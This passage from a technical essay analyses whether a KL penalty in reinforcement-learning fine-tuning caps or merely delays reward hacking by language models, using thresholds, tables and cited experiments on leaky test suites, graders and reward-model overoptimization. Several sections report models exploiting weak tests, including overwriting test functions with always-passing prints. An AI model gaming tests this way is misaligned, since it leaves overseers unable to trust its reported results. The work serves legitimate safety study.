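"Crossover" is a more accurate name for such a smooth change. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the word for a related effect. The paper measured how fast the output distribution of Pythia 70M, a small language model, changed with sampling temperature. This temperature rescales the model's own log-probabilities and involves no reward. For one prompt, the rate of change peaked at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. The paper compares the peak at 0.5 to the Schottky anomaly, a bump in the heat capacity of systems with finitely many energy levels. A similar peak appeared in a basic model that draws words independently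 according to their overall frequency. An exploit competing with honest answers that all earn the same reward is a system with two energy levels, so its switch is the same kind of crossover, though much narrower when L is large.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, apply the physics directly to training under a KL penalty. They group an agent's outputs into states, such as which safety test to run next, and write the optimum over these states as an exponential tilt with β as the temperature. For small β, they derive

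mean reward ≈ R_max − A · exp(−Δ/β),

where R_max is the highest reward, Δ is the gap between the two highest rewards, and A is Δ times the reference odds of the second-best states against the best ones. If the exploit is the best state and honest answers are the second best, those odds are exp(L), and the correction becomes Δr · exp(L − Δr/β). This is the upper tail of the logistic curve. At the critical β, the correction equals the whole reward advantage, twice its true size, so the approximation works only well past the threshold. Song and Zhu do not derive a threshold from it.

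The paper's experiments do not test a sharp threshold either. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on one task with eight states and another with twelve, where each choice had seven or four valid options with graded rewards. If the reference model chose evenly among seven options, the best one would start with a 14% share and an L of only 1.8 nats, so no option was rare enough to show a sudden takeover. The paper uses "emergence" to mean a rising correlation between the agent's transitions and a single ranking of the states, and the predicted correlation changes smoothly with β.

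### Averages over prompts

The prompts in a training run differ in L but usually share one β, so they switch at different points. Suppose four prompts have exploits that each carry a reward advantage of 1, with reference probabilities from one in a thousand to one in a trillion.

| β | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 3% |
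| 0.1 | 96% | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 24% |
| 0.07 | 99.9% | 62% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 40% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 33% | 0.05% | 58% |
| 0.04 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 7% | 76% |
| 0.03 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The average exploit rate rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.154 to 0.036, a factor of more than four. On the prompt where the exploit's initial probability is one in a million, the same rise takes a factor of only 1.4. With hundreds of prompts, the average would rise smoothly rather than in separate steps. The rise is even more gradual because the exploit's reward advantage varies between prompts, and is zero where honest answers already earn full marks.

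A model's overall rate of cheating can therefore rise gradually even if every prompt switches abruptly. Rates for individual prompts can distinguish this from a gradual rise on each prompt. If the thresholds are sharp and widely spread, most prompts at any given β should have an exploit share close to 0 or 1, as most do in each row of the table.

Averaging over prompts can also change a statistic that is constant on every prompt, such as the pooled proportion of wrong answers that Li and colleagues measured. They show that as β falls to zero, the total shift approaches −Cov(p, w)/E[p], where p is a prompt's reference pass rate, w is the wrong share of its accepted answers, and the covariance and mean are taken across prompts. The shift is positive when prompts with lower pass rates tend to have a larger wrong share.

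Disordered magnets show a similar blurring. *Weak first order transition in the three-dimensional site-diluted Ising antiferromagnet* (2007) studies a model magnet in which some sites, chosen at random, have no magnetic atom. The transition temperature varies between samples because it depends on how many atoms each one has. This variation shrinks as one over the square root of the system's volume, while the rounding within a single pure system shrinks as one over the volume. The same reasoning applies to exploits that require n unusual choices, if the improbability of each choice varies independently from prompt to prompt. The relative spread of L then falls as 1/√n and the width on each prompt as 1/n, so for long exploits the variation between prompts causes most of the blur.

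### A price and a budget

A fixed β penalizes each nat of divergence at the same rate, while a KL budget limits the total divergence. The best policy under a budget is also an exponential tilt, with β set so that the divergence just reaches the budget. The two methods therefore lead to the same family of policies, but the exploit share responds differently to a change in β than to a change in the budget.

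To give the exploit a share p, a policy needs a divergence of at least

KL = p · L − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

apart from a negligible term when the exploit is rare. The term p · L is a straight line in p, and H(p) is never more than 0.69 nats, so the curve is almost straight. In the running example, a cap of 1 nat allows an exploit share of 9.5%, a cap of 5 nats allows 41%, and a cap of 10 nats allows 76%. The share reaches 100% at 13.8 nats, and there is no jump along the way.

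The same near-straightness explains why the policy responds abruptly to β. Dymetman shows that the least divergence needed for a given mean reward is the Legendre dual of ln Z, so its slope with respect to reward is 1/β. Choosing β therefore selects the point on the curve with that slope. In the running example, the slope is 11.6 at a share of 10% and 16.0 at 90%, so a small change in β moves the policy most of the way along the curve. Caps of 1 and 10 nats correspond to β values of 0.087 and 0.067, so raising the cap tenfold is equivalent to lowering β by 23%.

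Melting ice behaves in the same two ways. If the room rises above 0 °C, all the ice eventually melts. If the ice instead receives a fixed amount of heat, a proportional part of it melts, and the mixture stays at 0 °C. *Simulations in statistical physics and biology* describes such a mixed state as two phases separated by an interface. The policy's mixture has no interface, because each response is either an exploit or an honest answer, and only the proportions vary.

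An exploit's rarity gives less protection under a KL cap than under a fixed KL penalty. Under a cap of 10 nats, an exploit with reference probability p can reach a share of a little more than 10/L, where L = ln(1/p). Even an exploit with a reference probability of one in a trillion can therefore reach 39%. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, the same exploit's share is 0.05%. Keeping the one-in-a-million exploit below 1% would require a cap of 0.08 nats, which would also prevent almost any legitimate improvement.

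Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the largest gain in mean reward under any KL budget equals β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences. In the running example at 10 nats, the reverse divergence is 10, the forward divergence is 1.44 and β is 0.0667, so the gain is 0.76. Earlier work had described the gain as growing with the square root of the divergence. This is exact when rewards are normally distributed, with a gain of √(2·KL) for a variance of 1. Raising the budget from 1 to 10 nats multiplies the gain by 3.2 under a square-root law but by 8 in the running example, so a reward that keeps rising in proportion to the divergence is one possible sign of a rare exploit.

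Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the whole trade-off before training, using only samples from the reference model and their rewards. The estimates converge to the true values as the number of samples grows, but they converge slowly when the exploit is rare. If the exploit appears in one in a million responses to the coding task, a set of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the estimated gain is zero at every budget.

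### Holding a target divergence

Suppose that the controller of Ziegler and colleagues, which changes β by up to 2% per step, runs on the coding task with a target of 10 nats, and that the policy is always at the exact optimum for the current β. If β starts at 0.1, the exploit share is initially 2.2% and the divergence is only 0.19 nats. Because the divergence is below the target, the controller cuts β by 2% per step. Honest answers earn nothing on this task, so the divergence can rise only through more exploitation. After 18 steps β is 0.0695 and the exploit share is 64%. The share then settles near 76%, whereas a fixed β of 0.1 would have kept it at 2.2%. If the run had started at β = 0.05, where the share is 99.8%, the controller would have raised β and brought the share down to the same 76%.

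When honest answers differ in quality, part of the KL budget goes to better honest answers. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed honest rewards with mean 0 and variance 1, and a one-in-a-million exploit with a reward of 6. Ziegler and colleagues used the targets in the rows for 6, 8 and 10 nats, though on style tasks with no known exploit of this kind.

| Target divergence | Exploit share when honest answers all fail | Exploit share when honest rewards vary |
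|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 19% |
| 6 nats | 48% | 27% |
| 8 nats | 63% | 44% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 62% |

With a small KL budget, improving honest answers gives more reward per nat than the exploit does, and the exploit stays rare. As the budget grows, further honest improvement takes more nats, and most of the added budget goes to the exploit.

When the trade-off between reward and KL divergence is almost straight, a small change in the learned reward could move the optimum by several nats. This might explain why Ziegler and colleagues' runs with the same β sometimes ended at different divergences. But their policies were also well short of the optimum after the usual two million samples, so runs with different seeds may have progressed at different speeds.

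The controller also applies one β to the whole batch, so it limits the average divergence, while each prompt has only a fixed penalty per nat. With the four prompts from the earlier table and an average target of 10 nats, β settles at about 0.043. The exploit share is then above 99.9% on the two prompts with the most common exploits, 93% on the one-in-a-billion prompt and 1% on the one-in-a-trillion prompt. Cheating is almost universal on three prompts and rare on the fourth, although the average share of 74% looks like a partial takeover.

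For very rare exploits, the controller's steps can be too coarse to hold a mixture even on a single prompt. Near the threshold, a 2% change in β changes Δr/β by about 2% of L. For a one-in-a-million exploit that is 0.28 nats, a small part of the 4.39-nat switch. For an exploit with probability 1e-100 it is 4.6 nats, so a single step can move the optimum across the whole switch. If the policy followed the optimum closely, the exploit share would swing above and below the target.

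## The view that the penalty sets a lasting limit

One can read the threshold as a guarantee. If a developer keeps β well above the critical value, the best possible policy rarely cheats, so training towards it cannot make cheating common, however long it runs. The argument is most persuasive when one treats the optimum as the result of Bayesian updating.

### Prior odds and evidence

In Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by a factor that measures how strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis. The exploit's odds have the same structure:

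odds of the exploit at the optimum = odds under the reference model × exp(Δr/β).

Korbak and colleagues call the reference model the prior and exp(r/β) the evidence from the reward. For the one-in-a-million exploit at β = 0.1, the prior odds are 1 to 999,999, and the evidence multiplies them by exp(10), or about 22,000, which gives the 2.2% share calculated earlier. At β = 0.05, the same reward multiplies the odds by about 485 million. So β sets how much one point of reward counts as evidence.

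The prior carries useful information about cheating because the reference model learned from text that people wrote, and people seldom write a sorting function that recognises five particular lists. If the reward has a flaw, the evidence is faulty, and the prior limits how far that evidence can move the policy. Korbak and colleagues do not claim that the prior gives this protection. They note that language models can exploit errors in a reward model, but they list this among the shortcomings of the training method that their analysis leaves aside.

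Their own concern was the case without a penalty, where the optimum gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, or to several responses if they tie. An exploit that scores 0.001 more than every honest answer would then get all the probability. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the same margin multiplies the exploit's odds by only 1.01.

Korbak and colleagues also point out that one can sample from such a posterior without training, by drawing responses from the original model and discarding some of them. For the exponential tilt, the rule is to keep a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the running example at β = 0.1, this keeps every exploit and one honest failure in 22,000. On average, a million draws yield one exploit and 45 honest failures, and a billion yield a thousand exploits and 45,000 honest failures. The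 exploit share is 2.2% in both cases because drawing more responses does not change the proportions.

### Why more training does not raise the ceiling

During training, the penalty takes more from the exploit's reward as the policy produces it more often. For the one-in-a-million exploit at β = 0.1, the rewards adjusted for the penalty are:

| Exploit share under the current policy | Adjusted reward of the exploit | Adjusted reward of an honest failure |
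|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1% | 0.079 | 0.001 |
| 2.2% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10% | −0.151 | 0.011 |
| 50% | −0.312 | 0.069 |

Training makes the exploit more common while its rate is below 2.2%, because it earns more than an honest failure, but above that rate the penalty makes it earn less, so training makes it rarer. More steps, more samples or a better optimizer can bring the policy closer to 2.2%, but the objective does not favor going beyond it. How long the policy takes to get there is a separate question, and it is the main concern of those who think the penalty only delays a takeover.

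Korbak and colleagues separate two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution can fail to describe the desired behavior, or the training can fail to approximate the target. The ceiling is a property of the target, so it holds for any network and any algorithm that gets close to the optimum, but it need not hold for those that don't.

The ceiling also applies to exploits that nobody has discovered. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so the optimum cannot multiply the probability of any class of responses by more than exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, if all exploits together have a reference probability below one in 2.2 million, their total share at the optimum is below 1%. A developer can patch a test suite only against cheats someone has thought of, whereas applying the ceiling requires only an estimate of how rare cheating is overall. That estimate is hard to get for something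 so rare. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

Even this version of the argument needs two qualifications. A ceiling of 2.2% is about 22,000 times the exploit's initial probability, and a coding assistant at that optimum would cheat on this task about once in 46 attempts. The ceiling also holds only while β, the rewards and the reference model stay fixed. If the developer replaces the reference model with the current policy, the posterior becomes the new prior, and the same reward counts as evidence a second time.

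### When the exploit and honest success earn the same reward

The analysis so far assumes that every honest answer fails. On many coding tasks, though, the model sometimes solves the problem, and the verifier gives an honest solution the same reward of 1 as an exploit. The exponential tilt then scales the probability of both by the same factor, so the odds between them are the same as in the reference model at every β.

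Suppose the reference model solves a task honestly in 30% of its responses, uses an exploit in 0.1% and fails in the rest. Exploits then make up 0.33% of the answers that the verifier accepts. Lowering β makes failures rarer at the optimum and both honest solutions and exploits more common, but exploits remain 0.33% of accepted answers. This claim is much stronger than the ceiling, which requires β to stay above a critical value. Here the exploit never overtakes honest success, however far the developer lowers β.

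As β tends to zero, the optimum tends to what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on acceptance. Sampling from the reference model and discarding every response the verifier rejects gives the same distribution. Dymetman proves that the optimum converges to the filtered model in the probability of each response, in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses), and in forward KL divergence.

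The reverse divergence, from the optimum to the filtered model, remains infinite at every positive β because the optimum gives some probability to rejected responses and the filtered model gives them none. It is infinite for every ordinary language model for the same reason, so a developer cannot simply replace the penalized objective with this divergence.

A very small penalty also differs from no penalty. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes scores 1, including one that always cheats. Dymetman shows that any penalty, however small, breaks this tie in favour of the filtered model, because it is the closest to the reference model of all the policies that always pass. In the example, the filtered model has a divergence of 1.2 nats and the policy that always cheats has a divergence of 6.9 nats. At β = 0.001, they score 0.9988 and 0.9931. The filtered model scores higher by less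 than 0.006, which sampling noise could easily hide during training.

Li and colleagues track the hack fraction, which is the exploits' share of accepted probability on each prompt, averaged over prompts. The optimum has the same hack fraction as the reference model. Idealized training also preserves it at every step, even without a penalty, if each update multiplies every response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward and then renormalizes. In their multiplication task, where they could compute the probability of all 100 possible answers exactly, 400 such updates changed the hack fraction by less than one part in a hundred million.

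They also tested the penalty on a network trained in the ordinary way. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per prompt, a different one for each. Without a penalty, training reduced the hack fraction by about 10 percentage points from about 13%. Raising β to 0.3 returned it to its starting value, as the theory predicts, but cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. At β = 0.3, the tilt multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by only 28, which is too little on prompts that the starting model almost never solved. The penalty therefore kept the model at its starting mix of correct answers and hacks when changing that mix would have been an improvement.

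### A comparison of leaky and hardened test suites

The most careful evidence that real language models inherit their errors comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which trained models on programming tasks with weak tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. The tasks came from MBPP, a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Another project had written about 105 extra tests per task. One group of runs earned reward for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Everything else was the same, including the model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), 250 training tasks, five random seeds and 400 training steps.

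The training algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt, here eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer counted as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

Before training, Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the starting model and found that 15.3% of the passing answers, pooled over tasks, were false positives. In the runs with the leaky tests, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no detectable trend. The pattern across tasks also persisted, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between a task's false-positive rate before training and its rate during training. On tasks where the audit had found leaks, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

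Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models:

| Model | Correlation between false-positive rates before and during training | Excess of false positives on leaky tasks | Trend over 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | Flat |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 0.81 | 45.6 points | Slight decline |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | Flat |

Training on leaky tests did little measurable harm. On 292 tasks outside the training set, scored with the extra tests, the Qwen models trained on the hardened tests did 0.20 percentage points better than those trained on the leaky tests. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no growth in false positives either, although there were too few Llama runs to rule out a rise of about four points.

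Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 recurring kinds of false positive. In nine of the 11, the characteristic error was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong answers as it was after training. A different way of pooling the data reduces the nine to seven. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching new ones, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

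These results closely match the inheritance prediction, but they are not evidence that the penalty works, because Zhang trained with β = 0. They match because a false positive and a correct program in the same group earn the same reward, so GRPO has no signal that favours one over the other. The penalized optimum also keeps their odds fixed because their rewards are equal.

Two features of the experiment also made inheritance likely. First, pass rates on held-out MBPP tasks rose by only 2 to 3 points, which suggests that the policies stayed fairly close to where they started. Second, the false positives were ordinary mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 of them in the Qwen runs, judged 48% to be wrong programs, and attributed the rest to faulty extra tests and similar problems. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. An exploit that works the same way on every task, such as overwriting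 the tests, may spread differently, and some trained models depart from the inherited mixture.

### When honest success is rarer than the exploit

Inheritance protects a model only where the reference model solves the task honestly more often than it cheats, which may not be true of hard tasks. Suppose the reference model solves a task honestly once in 10,000 responses and uses an exploit once in 1,000, and both earn a reward of 1.

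| β | Fails | Solves the task honestly | Uses the exploit | Exploits among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 99.89% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 1.3% | 12.8% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 8.7% | 87.3% | 91% |
| 0.05 | under 0.001% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 91% |

The last column is the same for every β. The filtered model is the fully accepted policy closest to the reference model, and on this task it cheats 91% of the time. A large β can still keep the exploit rare, but it does so by making all success rare. At β = 0.43 the exploit share is 1%, but the model solves the task honestly only 0.1% of the time. On the earlier task with 30% honest success, the same β gives an honest success rate of 81%, so one coefficient can allow real progress on easy tasks and almost none on hard ones.

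Ordinary benchmarks contain tasks of this kind. Zhang examined tasks on which every passing answer in the initial audit was a false positive. In training groups with both passing and failing answers, 94.6% of the rewarded answers to these tasks were false positives. Only 14.9% of these groups contained a correct program, compared with 98.8% on tasks with no measured leaks. When a group contains no correct program, all the reinforcement goes to wrong ones.

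Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, deliberately made honest reward scarce. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing all the tests, but the model could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. In roughly the first ten steps, both models often tried this and usually failed because their replacement tests still contained checks that their own programs did not pass. The models then turned to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded, and after about step 25 they returned to overwriting the tests, now with print statements that always pass. By the end of training, with access to the test function, Phi cheated on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

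Wu and Tang tested whether scarcity caused the return to cheating in two ways. First, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi then kept solving problems and never returned to cheating, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to it. Second, they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10. With each reduction, successful cheating began earlier in both models.

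Wu and Tang list a KL penalty of β = 0.001 for their main comparison and do not restate it for the runs with a limit on correct answers. With a reward difference of 3, that β puts the threshold at 3,000 nats, so an exploit would overtake failed attempts even if its reference probability were 1 in 10^1,300. This figure is only a rough guide because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but this rescaling would not bring the threshold near the log-improbability of a realistic exploit. The penalty was far too weak to usefully limit the exploit relative to failed attempts, so the takeover is not evidence against the claim that a strong penalty sets such a limit.

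The results are consistent with the odds argument, but they don't measure the odds. Easier problems raise the reference model's rate of honest success, which is the quantity that matters in the formula. The limit on correct answers instead removes honest successes from the update after the model has produced them, so it changes the training signal and not the reference model. A direct test would compare the exploits' share of accepted answers on each prompt before and after training, which label counts pooled over a whole training step don't allow.

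In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded the step at which at least half of a run's responses were cheating, using 325 training runs on LeetCode problems. Runs that started with easy problems and moved to harder ones reached this point earlier than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because correct answers are rarer on the hard problems that come late in such a run, so cheating faces weaker competition, but they did not isolate this effect experimentally. They also found that the initial rate of cheating alone does not determine when it becomes dominant, so the reference model's odds cannot fully explain what happens during training.

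If the odds under the reference model decide the outcome, changing those odds or the verifier can reduce exploits. In the hard example, if extra supervised training raised honest success from one in 10,000 to one in 100 and left the exploit's probability unchanged, exploits would fall from 91% of accepted answers to 9%. Repairing a test so that it rejects the exploit removes the exploit's reward. Zhang found that the leaks were concentrated enough to make this practical. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives, although some of those false positives come from errors in the extra tests rather than in the programs.

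Finding the tasks to repair is harder where honest success is rare. In the hard example, a developer would need about 900 samples from the reference model, on average, to see one accepted answer, correct or not. With 16 samples per task, as Zhang used, there is a 98% chance that the audit sees none and gives no estimate. Zhang's audit could not score 21 of the 250 training tasks. Even when four answers are accepted and all are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate extends to 60%.

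## The view that the penalty only delays takeover

Below the critical value of β, the optimum is a policy that mostly cheats, and the penalty can only make training take longer to reach it. People who think the penalty just delays takeover believe that real training usually falls below the critical value. Developers often choose small coefficients or none at all, and some move the reference model during the run. How much this matters depends partly on the length of the delay, which one can calculate.

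### How the odds change during training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters to raise the objective. The natural policy gradient measures the size of each adjustment by how much it changes the output probabilities. With this method, if the policy can set the probability of every response independently, the log-probability of a response rises at a rate equal to its reward after the KL deduction, minus the policy's average of that quantity. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) uses the same rule for controllers that act continuously in time.

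Let ℓ be the log odds of the exploit against honest answers. The policy's average is the same for both classes, so it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

dℓ/dt = Δr − β(ℓ + L).

Training starts at the reference model, where ℓ = −L and the penalty is zero, so the log odds first rise at the full rate Δr. Each nat gained then slows the rise by β. The rise stops at ℓ = Δr/β − L, which is the value at the optimum. The solution is

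ℓ(t) = −L + (Δr/β)(1 − e^(−βt)),

and the exploit overtakes honest answers when ℓ = 0, at time

t = −(1/β) ln(1 − βL/Δr).

If β is at or above Δr/L, this logarithm is undefined and the exploit never overtakes. With no penalty, the log odds rise in a straight line and cross zero at t = L/Δr. One unit of time is the amount of training needed, without a penalty, for a reward advantage of 1 to add one nat to the log odds. The number of steps this takes depends on the learning rate.

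For the one-in-a-million exploit with a reward advantage of 1:

| β | Time until the exploit overtakes | Delay factor | Exploit share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 1.08 | over 99.99% |
| 0.03 | 17.8 | 1.3 | over 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 23.5 | 1.7 | 99.8% |
| 0.07 | 48.8 | 3.5 | 62% |
| 0.08 | never | none | 21% |
| 0.1 | never | none | 2.2% |

The penalty delays the takeover when β is below the critical value of 0.072 and caps the exploit when β is above it. The delay multiplies the time to takeover by −ln(1 − u)/u, where u is the ratio of β to its critical value. At half the critical value, the takeover comes 39% later. To double the time, β has to be about 80% of the critical value, and to multiply it by ten, β has to be within 0.005% of it. A long delay therefore occurs only if β happens to fall just below the critical value. In most cases the penalty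 either prevents the takeover or less than doubles the time it takes.

Early in training, it is hard to tell whether the penalty is preventing takeover or only delaying it. At t = 13.8, when an unpenalized run reaches an exploit share of 50%, the share is 2.1% at β = 0.05 and 0.4% at β = 0.08. A developer who stopped there would find cheating rare in both runs. By t = 40, the share is 97% at β = 0.05 and 14% at β = 0.08.

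The distance to the final log odds shrinks by a factor of e every 1/β units of time, so a run with a larger β settles sooner and at a lower share. Similar convergence holds in more general settings. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023) proves exponential convergence for problems with many successive decisions, and *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) shows that the rate can be any number below the regularization strength. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves fast convergence for a version of the natural gradient on the KL-penalized objective when the policy's unnormalized log-probabilities are linear in its parameters.

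The calculation uses the natural gradient and assumes that every honest answer earns the same reward, that the reference model stays fixed, and that each update follows the exact average gradient. In practice, training cannot reinforce an exploit until the policy has produced one. Under the ordinary gradient, with one adjustable number for each of the two classes, the log odds move at the rate above multiplied by 2p(1 − p), where p is the exploit's current share. This factor is tiny when p is one in a million, so the run spends nearly all its time at very low p, where the KL deduction is small. The penalty then adds only about 6% to the crossing time at β = 0.05, and 8% at β = 0.07. The ceiling is the same under either gradient, but the delay can be much shorter than the delays in the table.

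Real training is more complicated than both versions. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses ordinary gradient ascent for the same kind of linear policy and notes that the penalized objective is not concave everywhere in the parameters. Its curvature can also grow as the reference model's rarest response becomes less likely, which limits the step sizes for which convergence can be proved.

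### The penalty as early stopping

The equation for ℓ holds for any two responses, not just for the two classes. The whole policy at time t is therefore an exponential tilt:

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(τ · r(y)), where τ = (1 − e^(−βt))/β.

Without a penalty, τ equals t. A penalized run therefore passes through the same policies as an unpenalized run, in the same order but later, and never gets past the policy that the unpenalized run reaches at time 1/β. Training forever at β = 0.08 gives the same result as training without a penalty and stopping at t = 12.5, shortly before the exploit overtakes at 13.8. The two runs follow the same path whatever the rewards are, including when honest answers have different rewards.

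In an early experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found something similar in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied how far one can optimize against an imperfect reward model before real quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then trained policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. The curve d(a − b ln d) fitted the gold scores well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy.

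Gao and colleagues then varied the KL coefficient β. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whichever coefficient they used. A penalty made the score level off earlier, an effect they compared to early stopping. They set β to 0 in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

The idealized calculation predicts this, and it also fits their observation that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. For normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1, the calculation gives an unpenalized run a divergence of t²/2. But the calculation also predicts that the proxy score should depend only on divergence, and penalized runs got a higher proxy score than unpenalized runs at the same divergence. Their gold score was no higher, so the gap between the two scores was larger. The penalized policies had therefore changed in a different way,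 as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out.

Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the drift from the starting model even when β is 0. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

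Later work partly supports this view. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training the open model Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge model that graded answers without reasoning first, then checking the results with a stronger judge. The default KL weight was 0, and the other weights tested were 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies exploited the weaker judge to a similar extent at every weight, which the paper calls consistent with Gao and colleagues. However, even at 0.1 the tilt can multiply the odds of a response by 22,000 for each point of reward, so the experiment may not have included a penalty strong enough to matter.

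Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the coefficient β to matter. They prove that the difference between optimizing the true reward and optimizing a proxy grows with the proxy's error and with 1/β, and they suggest this explains the falling gold curves. The result is compatible with early stopping, because a smaller β corresponds to a later stopping time.

If the penalty works like early stopping, the developer needs to know when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about them only from M pairwise comparisons. They prove that no policy within a KL budget of K nats can gain more than

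σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

in average true reward, where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of n draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. They recommend a budget of about ln(pM), since a larger one risks optimizing errors in the proxy.

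To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. With 300,000 comparisons, the recommended budget would be 12.6 nats if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, and 5.7 nats if each helped only with the prompt it came from. Using the one-in-a-million exploit in every response takes 13.8 nats, and doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats to the budget. With a learned reward, true quality may therefore stop improving before a rare exploit takes over, so a developer who measures true quality would have a reason to stop training. The experiments used best-of-N selection (keeping the highest-scoring of N responses) and direct tilting rather than reinforcement learning, so they do not show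 how fast a training run uses up its budget.

### Coefficients in published recipes

The argument that training ends up below the critical β relies mainly on the coefficients that developers use. Under the threshold rule, the rarest exploit that a published coefficient β would let through has a log-improbability of Δr/β.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared coefficients from 0.05 to 1 on mathematics problems with a verifier. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, searched for the best coefficient on two tasks with learned rewards and used 0.05 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.001 on GSM8K. The table uses Δr = 1 unless the source's reward for a correct answer is larger.

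| Source and task | β | Δr | Log-improbability it can overcome (nats) | Rarest exploit that can take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news articles | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit posts | 0.03 | 1 | 33 | 1 in 300 trillion |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summaries | 0.03 to 0.1 | 1 | 33 to 10 | 1 in 300 trillion to 1 in 22,000 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, instructions | 0.03 to 0.15 | 1 | 33 to 6.7 | 1 in 300 trillion to 1 in 790 |
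| Shah and colleagues, mathematics | 0.05 to 1 | 1 | 20 to 1 | 1 in 485 million to 1 in 2.7 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.05 | 2 | 40 | 1 in 2 × 10^17 |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, GSM8K | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 10^434 |
| Wu and Tang, LeetCode | 0.001 | 3 | 3,000 | 1 in 10^1,300 |

The one-in-a-million exploit makes up less than half of the optimal policy's output in the rows with the strongest penalty, and takes over in the others. At β = 0.001 the penalty hardly protects against that exploit, since it delays the takeover by less than 1%. The figures for learned rewards are less certain than those for verifiers, because the scale of a reward model's scores varies between projects.

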